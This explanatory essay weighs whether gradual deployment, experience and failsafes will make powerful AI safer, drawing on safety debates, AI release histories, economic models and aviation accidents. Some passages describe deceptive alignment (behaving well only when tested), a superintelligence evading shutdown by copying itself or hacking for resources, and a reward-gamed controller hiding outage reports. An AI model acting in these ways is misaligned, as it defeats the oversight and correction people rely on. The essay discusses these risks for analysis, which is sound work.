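# Whether Experience and Failsafes Will Make Later AI Safer

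## What does the claim say, and what has to be true for it to hold?

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety worry that AI systems could come to control things society cannot do without while pursuing aims nobody meant them to have. A common reply is that AI will not get that much control right away. By the time it does, people will have worked with it for years, seen it go wrong in small ways, repaired it and tested ways of stopping it. People who make this argument conclude that powerful future systems will be safer than they seem when we imagine them arriving today.

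Suppose a power grid adopts an AI system in stages. In the first year the system only forecasts demand and suggests which plants to run, and a human operator decides. A few years later it drafts the switching orders and the operators approve them. Then it runs the grid alone on quiet nights. During a heatwave in year six, its demand forecast is wrong and a town loses power for an afternoon. Engineers trace the fault, retrain the system and add a rule that returns control to the old software whenever the forecast differs too much from the meter readings. In year ten the system runs the whole grid. By then everyone in the control room has dealt with AI before, and the handback rule has already worked twice when the operators needed it.

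The grid is a crucial resource, something society cannot do without or easily take back. Other examples are money, weapons, computing power and the process of building AI. The handback rule is a failsafe, a device or rule that stops a system or limits the damage when it goes wrong, like an off switch or a trading halt. Gradual deployment means releasing AI in steps of rising capability, access or responsibility, and correcting faults between the steps. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. By year ten the grid system is also an agent, because it carries out multi-step tasks by acting on the world rather than only answering questions.

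The heatwave error was an ordinary accident. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes such accidents from misalignment. In a case of misalignment, nobody has bad intentions and the system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what the developer or user intended. For example, a grid controller rewarded in training for few reported outages might learn to suppress the reports, and it would then do very well on the measure its owners were watching.

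Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Some people who discuss these risks doubt that it is possible, or that the word has a clear meaning, but the concept matters a good deal to the argument below.

The claim is older than ChatGPT. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued that superintelligent machines will not take anyone by surprise because "we will have lots of experience already". He expects merely grumpy machines first, then more belligerent ones, before any evil ones, with people adjusting the machines and their surroundings throughout. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that AI is like any other technology, in that engineers develop it incrementally, test it before they use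 it and keep adjusting it for safety. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and Pinker credits this to people who studied accident statistics and made changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the claim is the hardest to dismiss because it supplies a mechanism. They argue that organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone considered putting it in charge of a factory.

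### The five conditions

Laid out as an argument, the claim has five premises.

1. Control of crucial resources passes to AI late and by steps.
2. Early failures are visible and survivable.
3. Lessons from earlier systems carry over to later ones.
4. People act on the lessons, and failsafes hold.
5. There is enough time for all of this.

Therefore, by the time AI controls crucial resources, experience and failsafes will have made it safer.

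The first condition would be false if AI gained control of the power grid, money or computing power before people had much practice with it, or in a single jump. A company afraid of its competitors might hand over control early, or a capable enough system might take it by breaking into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but they left military AI out of their analysis. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. A company could also hand AI development over to its own models internally, with none of the steps visible to the public.

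Visibility, the first half of condition two, varies a lot between technologies. When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attribution is extremely hard with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and researchers still disagree about the harm. A worse possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under evaluation and badly once it has enough power. A trial exposes the paperclip robot only if the robot does not recognise it as a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that AI will help to solve. If they are wrong, their filter lets the worst systems through. Survivability can fail separately, because the first failure that reveals a fault might be one from which nobody recovers.

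The third condition is that lessons from earlier systems carry over to later ones. It is false if later systems differ in the respects that the old fixes relied on. For example, a power company may know very well how a forecasting tool behaves but know very little about an agent that bargains with other agents over the price of electricity. The problem is most severe at the first critical try, the first time an AI system could take irreversible control if it were misaligned, because no earlier system will have been in that position.

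Condition four concerns both people and devices, and the claim fails if either part is false. Engineers may understand a fault perfectly, but their employer may release the system anyway because a competitor is close behind. Races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and Narayanan and Kapoor list garment factories, meatpacking and steamboats among the industries that had them before regulation made companies bear the costs. An off switch might not work, or using it might do more harm than anyone will accept once hospitals depend on the system.

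Condition five is that people can diagnose a fault, repair it and, where necessary, pass a law between the first failure that teaches something and the point where correction becomes impossible. If they need longer, the claim fails even if the other four conditions hold. Informed people disagree most plainly about this condition. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual year-on-year change, wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research. Both camps expect continuous progress, but continuous progress can still be too fast for people to correct a fault in time.

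Even if each of the five conditions is likely to hold, all five together may not be. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 59 percent. That number is only an illustration, because the conditions are surely not independent. A sudden speed-up in AI progress, for example, would undermine the first, second and fifth together. A failed condition also doesn't imply disaster. It removes one reason to expect later AI to be safe, but there may be others. Pinker, for instance, thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and if he is right, a powerful AI system might be harmless even to people with no experience of it.

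### The checkpoints argument

The closest thing in print to a formal version of the claim is in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by a group of philosophers and policy researchers (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). They call it the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They assembled it from remarks by several people and do not attribute all of it to any one of them.

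One source, Pinker, wrote that without human cooperation a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". His advice on an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer was "Don't build one." Another source is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Wouldn't humans notice that computers wanted to destroy them, he asked in 2016 remarks printed by Gizmodo, and start turning the computers off? He described a race to the last computer as the plot of a movie.

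*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, is the fullest source for the claim. They argue that AI depends on people for its energy, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably see that it needs people, much as people need the plants that make their oxygen, and want to preserve humanity. It could do without people only if the whole economy were automated, from mining to chip-making to shipping. That is a long way off, and people can intervene at each major step towards it.

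Swoboda and colleagues distil all this into five checkpoints:

- whether to build a superintelligent AI at all;
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs to exist and function;
- whether to develop a fully automated economy;
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological warfare;
- whether to shut it down if it begins to pose a threat.

The argument is that people have an opportunity to intervene at any checkpoint, so they can prevent the threat from materialising. This is a much weaker claim than the one about experience, because it establishes that people have chances to stop but not that they get better at using them. It includes conditions one and four in some form, but has no counterpart to condition three and touches on condition five only by remarking that the road is long.

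Swoboda and colleagues judge a checkpoint by whether it comes before or after a superintelligence exists. They place four of the five after, and have little confidence in those four. A superintelligence could get resources and weapons without anyone granting them, by making money in financial markets, persuading or impersonating people, and breaking into military networks through software flaws that nobody else had found. It would also expect an attempt to switch it off. It could prepare by copying itself to many places, or by embedding itself so deeply in power grids and payment networks that a shutdown would badly hurt the people who ordered it.

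Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build, more promising. It still requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and then to cooperate so that nobody builds it. Recognition is hard because models have shown abilities that were difficult to predict, and because tools for inspecting a model's inner workings sometimes give explanations that are plausible but wrong. As evidence that cooperation is hard too, they cite the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked for a six-month pause in AI development. No leading developer paused. That is discouraging, though perhaps less so than they suggest. People who trust in experience are counting on companies to change course after a disaster, and a refusal to pause before one does not settle whether they would.

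The harsh judgment on the four later checkpoints depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Swoboda and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intelligence that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains", and they count planning, persuasion and manipulation among those domains. If an opponent is far better than people at all of these, it follows almost immediately that people will not contain it by noticing a problem and shutting it down. The definition does not show that anyone can build such an opponent, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

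The verdict leaves open the large case of AI that gains crucial resources while still well below superintelligence, such as the grid controller of year ten. It may be superb at balancing a grid but no better than a salesman at persuading a guard to let it through. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that power comes less from individual intelligence than from a place in society. An average person today can order drinks from overseas, while a Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. An AI system of roughly human ability would therefore have about as much power as people chose to grant it, and its earnings would probably go to its owners. It would gain power slowly, if at all. Checkpoints could work in this kind of world, although Grace adds that such systems might still take power in the long run as they become more capable.

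But society could reach the middle three checkpoints before superintelligence exists, by automating much of its economy, and some of its weapons, with weaker AI that seemed perfectly reliable. Richards and colleagues themselves say that autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be dangerous with or without superintelligence. Each such step gives people experience, but it also leaves less under human control when a much stronger system replaces the weaker one. The same ten years of AI on the grid can therefore count both for and against the claim.

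The off switch was Schmidt's reason not to worry in 2016, but by 2024 Schmidt described it as something people had to secure in advance. Fortune (2024) reported an interview in which Schmidt said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and that people must make sure the system cannot counteract the attempt.

### The modest version and the strong version

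The claim that experience will make AI safer has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version is that a society runs a lower risk in handing crucial resources over to AI if it has first lived with AI for years and corrected it along the way. The strong version adds that the risk will then be so low that no special precautions are needed now, beyond the testing and regulation that any new technology gets.

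The modest version can hold even if the five conditions are only partly met, because carrying over half the lessons is better than carrying over none. But it could still be false. Ten smooth years might persuade a grid company to dismiss the staff who knew how to run things by hand, and its experience would then have left it worse off. The strong version requires nearly all of the conditions to hold, including in the bad cases, since those are what precautions are for. Unlike the modest version, it also requires that precautions people begin later will work as well as precautions they begin now.

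Richards and colleagues come closest to the strong version. They write that because of the checkpoints, "we will know in advance" when the danger is becoming credible. Until then, they would keep some research going but would not rank extinction by superintelligence as a global priority beside pandemics and nuclear war. Their best argument is that money and attention are finite, forecasts get worse the further out they reach, and rules written for an imaginary system may fit the real one badly. They think humanity is sensible to spend little on deflecting asteroids. Their case is strong if the warning does come early, which depends on conditions two and five.

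Someone can expect slow change without accepting the strong version of the claim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. But they also call for a broad range of defences, and they want resilience, which they call the most neglected of these, to become central.

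Pinker's accident figures are also a problem for the strong version of the claim. Death rates fell because governments and engineers responded to accidents by making changes. If they had relaxed and expected experience alone to make things safer, the rates would have fallen much less. A defender can reply that ordinary incentives will produce the necessary care even if nobody worries about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor do expect poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense. That seems right for faults that cost a company money every week. It is much less clear for a fault that appears only once, after the handover, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow for exceptions, such as a company so large that its carelessness might destroy civilisation by the time it ruined the company.

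## Why might gradual deployment make later AI safer?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted gradual deployment as a policy well before its systems could run anything as important as a power grid. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it would put each stronger system into use and learn from running it as it worked toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. It wrote that what seems right in theory often plays out strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. A developer who can't predict the problems is better off meeting them early, on weaker systems, to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios".

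Gradual deployment is meant to create some of the five conditions, especially visible early failures and lessons that carry over to later AI.

### What can improve between releases

The most obvious benefit is that developers can find faults before they do much harm. Users do things that nobody anticipated, so developers can't test for every failure before release. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that people often misused its models in different ways from those the company had feared most. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had apparently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns.

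Their more serious example is a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it, but its use in hospitals revealed that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis. During validation, the tool was therefore partly "predicting" cases that a doctor had already spotted.

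An AI company can also learn from deploying a model internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for long periods and gave to a limited group of its staff. The staff ran into failures that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access.

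Gradual deployment also gives people outside the companies time to react. In 2023, OpenAI hoped that governments would put regulation in place, and that people would work out what they wanted from AI, "while the stakes are relatively low". Something like this has happened in finance. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. They could do this without having foreseen the crash, but only because the crash was survivable and they had the authority to change the rules.

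Developers also need practice with safeguards. A filter meant to block dangerous requests to a chatbot can let some through, and it can also block harmless requests. Before release, a developer can learn a lot about which dangerous requests get through by paying people to attack the filter. But how often the filter blocks harmless requests depends on what millions of ordinary users ask for, which developers can't reproduce well in a laboratory. A company will be tempted to weaken a filter that annoys too many customers. So a developer that wants strong filters on a dangerous future model has good reason to tune them on an earlier one.

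Finally, current AI can help people check later AI. A model can critique another model's answer, and a person who reads both may catch a flaw they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI planned in 2023 to use AI this way, and by 2025 it had shown that such critiques help people notice flaws. Small steps in capability help because a checker is more likely to follow the work of a slightly stronger model than that of a vastly stronger one. OpenAI admits that the method is "not yet proven" for superintelligence.

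### Continuity, and the dispute over GPT-2

The more each AI system resembles the next, the more useful this experience is. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could learn little from weak systems and could only rehearse for AGI by treating those systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

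An AI system can be only slightly more useful than the last one and still work quite differently, so steadily growing usefulness is weaker evidence than it seems that lessons from earlier systems will apply to later ones. OpenAI's document calls models that reason step by step before they answer a "new paradigm", and it cautions that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

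In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment outweighed the benefits. The 2025 document lists alternatives to a general release, such as giving only trusted users access to a model, or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

The sharpest public argument about the policy concerned GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before becoming incoherent. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared malicious use, then released a partial version and, months later, the full one. Many academics thought the fear was overblown or a publicity stunt. In 2025 OpenAI attributed this caution to its old belief in a sudden jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes an earlier, harsher version of the statement, in which that belief led to treating models with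 caution "disproportionate to their apparent power".

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, rejected this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden jumps. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which made the release an early case of iterative deployment. Brundage worried about the burden of proof, because the new account seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could hold a model back and, in his words, "otherwise, just keep shipping".

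Brundage seems right that checking GPT-2 wasn't a mistake just because the model turned out to be fairly harmless. "Gradual deployment" can mean taking the next step unless someone proves that it is dangerous, or waiting for decent evidence that it is safe. The claim that experience makes AI safer is much more plausible under the second policy, because under the first a company can release the next model before using what it learned from earlier ones.

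### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also held back a model for fear of misuse, and this time the danger was easier to demonstrate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that on April 7 Anthropic began by giving only selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic warned that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences.

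About 50 partners used the model to search their own code. By June 2, 2026, they had found more than 10,000 security flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. It reported that the hard part was now verifying flaws, disclosing them and installing the repairs, rather than finding them.

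The public release followed on June 9, when Anthropic launched one underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners, came without some of the safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for everyone else, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flagged a request, such as one about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and some of the flagged requests were harmless.

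Anthropic had also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks all of a model's forbidden skills) in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic assumed that someone would eventually find one, so it relied on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that all must fail before harm occurs. For example, it would keep records of all traffic for 30 days to help catch attacks that got past the classifiers.

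This is close to a standard example of staged release, because defenders had two months to repair software before the public got a model of the same class. Those repairs help against any attacker, human or AI. The classifiers also extended ones Anthropic had run on earlier models.

The timing is less reassuring. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the robust safeguards that a general release would need. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the date was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic may have wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise,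 then settled for strong ones that also blocked a good deal of harmless work, which would reconcile the statements. But outsiders had to take the company's word for much of this, and the company had a commercial interest in judging its safeguards adequate.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government acted because officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic considered the method narrow and the flaws it had exposed minor. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and access returned the next day.

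This mildly supports the claim, since it shows that a government and a company can withdraw a leading model within hours. The withdrawal was easy, though, because nobody had relied on Fable 5 for more than three days. It also does not show that the law had adapted. Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and it asked for a transparent process set out in statute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

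### Slow adoption and the case for waiting

Hospitals, banks and grid companies decide for themselves when to rely on a model that a developer has released. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They collected about 50 examples of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are hard to validate, as the sepsis tool showed, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration impose further requirements.

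Self-driving cars show how safety concerns slow learning. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. The game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars needed more than two decades because developers could put only a limited number of imperfect cars on the road in each round.

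Adoption can be slow even where little is at risk. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factories first had to change their layouts and reorganise work around it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society gets a long period of supervised practice without anyone having to plan it. Their evidence is strongest for the past. Even so, the sepsis tool got into hospitals before anyone caught the fault, and patients suffered as a result. Project Glasswing is also hard to reconcile with a lag of decades. Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many partners were using it to write repairs for their software, and Anthropic was extending access to suppliers of power and water. Power grids depend on software, though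 repairing that software is very different from running a grid.

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues restated the position so that it depends less on slow technological progress. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to be widely available. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI more capable, and they plan to measure progress towards it. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers AI agents had produced. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace.

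But they don't want to preserve every obstacle. They object to resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers, and they ask how drug testing could become faster. This complicates the case for the claim, because people often want to remove the delays that give society time to learn, sometimes for excellent reasons.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson draws a bolder conclusion from gradual progress. He imagines many competing suppliers whose AI systems have similar abilities and improve slowly. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to the right places, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army might do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But owners and governments already face possible coups by human managers and officers, and Hanson thinks the usual protections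 would mostly be enough, with liability insurance to cover bystanders.

On this view, most work on controlling advanced AI should wait. Engineers have usually needed to see the details of a system before they could control it, and money invested now will pay for more analysis later. At 5 percent interest, a million dollars set aside today would pay for about 2.65 million dollars of research in twenty years. Hanson fairly challenges people who want early safety work, but don't expect AI to advance in unusually large jumps, to explain why early work is especially valuable.

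One answer to Hanson's argument is that some work takes years regardless of funding, so savings can't fully replace an early start. Another is that insurance works only if the insurer can pay, and some of these losses would destroy the insurer too. OpenAI also assumes continuity but concludes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Hanson's argument is more persuasive for the scheduling AI than for the army.

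### The economics of learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful, if the society can learn more about the risk over time. In the model, a new technology can spread through every sector of the economy and improves faster than the old one. It may also cause a disaster, in which case some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back to the old one. The disaster does more damage if the technology has become more capable by then.

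In their model, a sector should switch when its gain from using the new technology now exceeds μ × λ × η × L. The terms are:

- μ, the current probability that a disaster is coming at all;
- λ, the yearly rate at which it would then arrive;
- η, the chance that the sector could not switch back;
- L, the present value of what the sector would lose by being stuck.

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, and even odds of being stuck. The chance of being stuck in a disaster is therefore only half a percent a year, but L can be enormous. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, which falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years, so more sectors can safely adopt the technology. The best path is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster later. With these numbers, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology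 improves by 2.6 percent a year.

If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because the damage grows along with the technology. At the 4 percent discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use, a yearly loss that grows by 2.6 percent has a present value of about 71 times its first year's amount, and one that grows by 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times that amount. Short delays also matter less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. The more interesting result is that faster improvement favors slower adoption, since people usually treat rapid improvement as a reason to hurry.

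The model also gives little reason to expect that adoption will be gradual by itself. In the model, firms adopt AI too fast because part of the damage falls on other people. They may also adopt it first in the wrong areas. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, firms adopt AI slowly because unreliable AI hurts the firms themselves. Both accounts could be true, but of different harms. For harms that fall on outsiders, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes or a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt AI while the most dangerous ones must wait.

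One case for delay assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and questions it. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people learn only by using the technology, so they learn nothing by waiting. The chance of noticing a harm in the first period equals the level of adoption, measured as a share of full use. If people can also withdraw the technology, the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt faster. If they can't, that prospect makes an optimist more cautious, but it can still lead a pessimist to adopt some of the technology to find out whether it is harmful.

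Gans doubts that laboratory tests can reveal harms that depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. Gans also wants governments to fund a variety of AI designs, so that people have a good alternative if experience shows that the dominant design is harmful.

A small example shows why the disagreement between the two views matters. Suppose that full use of a technology earns 10 in each of two periods if it is harmless and loses 100 in each if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 20 percent. One period of full use is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average. After a period of full use, everyone knows whether the technology is harmful and can withdraw it without further loss. People can instead start with a pilot at 10 percent of full use, with a tenth of the gains and losses, and expand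 if nothing goes wrong. Let m be the chance that a pilot or a laboratory test misses a real harm.

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full use at once, withdrawn if harmful | −12 | 8 | −4 |
| 10% pilot, then full use if it finds no harm | −1.2 | 8 − 20m | 6.8 − 20m |
| Laboratory test, then full use if it finds no harm | 0 | 8 − 20m | 8 − 20m |

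A perfect pilot is worth 6.8, much better than rushing in. A pilot stops being worthwhile at m = 0.34, when it misses about one harm in three. An equally reliable laboratory test does slightly better than a pilot because it harms nobody while people learn. The pilot is better only if it catches at least 6 percentage points more of the harms than the laboratory test. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption and Gans's differ on roughly this point.

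Under Gans's assumption, a 10 percent pilot misses the harm 90 percent of the time. It is then worth −11.2, less than full use at once, and the best choice is never to adopt. Faster adoption can be better when the technology is less likely to be harmful. With a 10 percent chance of harm, one period of full use loses 1 on average, but full use at once is worth 8 over both periods because people keep the technology only if it proves harmless. The pilot is now worth 8.9 − 10m, where m is the share of harms it misses, so it beats full use at once only if m is below 9 percent. If nobody can withdraw the technology, full use at once is worth −2. Under Gans's assumption, the best first step is then 45 percent of full use, for an expected gain of about 1.

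Reversibility therefore matters as much as the odds, but withdrawing a system may be far harder in practice than in the example once people depend on it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

This advice makes sense because m depends on both the kind of harm and the size of the pilot. A fault like the sepsis tool's affects a large share of cases, so a pilot in a few hospitals would almost certainly find it. Any small pilot could miss a market crash that happens only when most traders use similar software. Even a large pilot would miss a misaligned AI system that behaved well because it recognised the pilot as a test. In the original example, where the chance of harm is 20 percent, a pilot that misses more than 40 percent of harms would not justify expansion even if it went well, because full use would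 still lose money on average.

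## How did other dangerous technologies learn from experience?

Nobody knows yet how many harms a trial of AI will miss. Older technologies have longer records, and commercial aviation has the most encouraging one.

### Fifty years of flying

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures the danger of flying in passenger deaths per boarding, because that gives a passenger's odds of dying on the trip. The MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports the worldwide figures from his 2024 paper with Jan Reig Torra.

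| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, or roughly 7 percent a year. Barnett finds that it has kept halving about every ten years, even though improvement should get harder as accidents get rarer.

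The paper mainly measures the trend, which Barnett fairly tentatively attributes to better technology such as collision-avoidance systems, a lot of training, and the work of public agencies. A comparison between countries suggests that the agencies and airlines matter a great deal. In 2018–2022, passengers in the countries with the worst records died at 36.5 times the rate of passengers in the countries with the best, even though airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models. The lessons were available to everyone, though older planes and poorer airports probably explain some of the gap.

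Aviation had to build a system for spreading lessons, and a crash in 1974 was part of the reason. A TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by setting up a confidential reporting system. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that licenses them, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an honest mistake that a pilot reports promptly.

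Airlines must also report accidents and serious incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates them and publishes its findings. It is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the FAA. It can't order changes, but the FAA can, and the FAA's strongest measure is to ground a whole type of aircraft. In 1979, after an engine tore off a DC-10 in Chicago and 273 people died, the FAA grounded US-registered DC-10s for about five weeks.

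Most of the information this system collects comes from flights that landed safely, so aviation can keep learning even though it has very few crashes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same system failed badly in 2018. The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had been flying since 1967. It had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing wanted MCAS to make the MAX handle like older 737s so that their pilots could switch to it with little new training.

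Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The version that went into service relied on one sensor at a time, could activate repeatedly, and did not appear in the instructions pilots received.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane dived into the sea with 189 people on board. The plane had developed the same fault the evening before, and the crew had saved that flight by switching off the motor that moves the tail. The next morning's pilots did not get a full account of what had happened.

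Investigators suspected MCAS within days. The FAA reminded pilots how to cut off the motor, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the MAX fly because it expected the reminder to be enough until the new software was ready. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew tried the procedure but still lost control, and another 157 people died. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed two days later and did not let it fly again for 20 months.

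This was a failure of the fourth condition, that people act on lessons and failsafes hold. The people responsible had a diagnosis and even a forecast, but they took the risk of leaving the planes in service until the repair was ready. It was also partly a failure of the third condition. Half a century of flights in older 737s provided good evidence about the parts that stayed the same, but none about MCAS. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, which made it easier for MCAS to pass as a small change to a familiar aircraft.

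In the claim's defense, aviation did learn. The grounding probably prevented most of those 15 crashes, and Boeing's new software compares two sensors and activates only once per event. But in Barnett's figures, both crashes count against the countries with the worst records because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, even though American engineers designed the system and an American agency approved it.

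### Rockets and reactors

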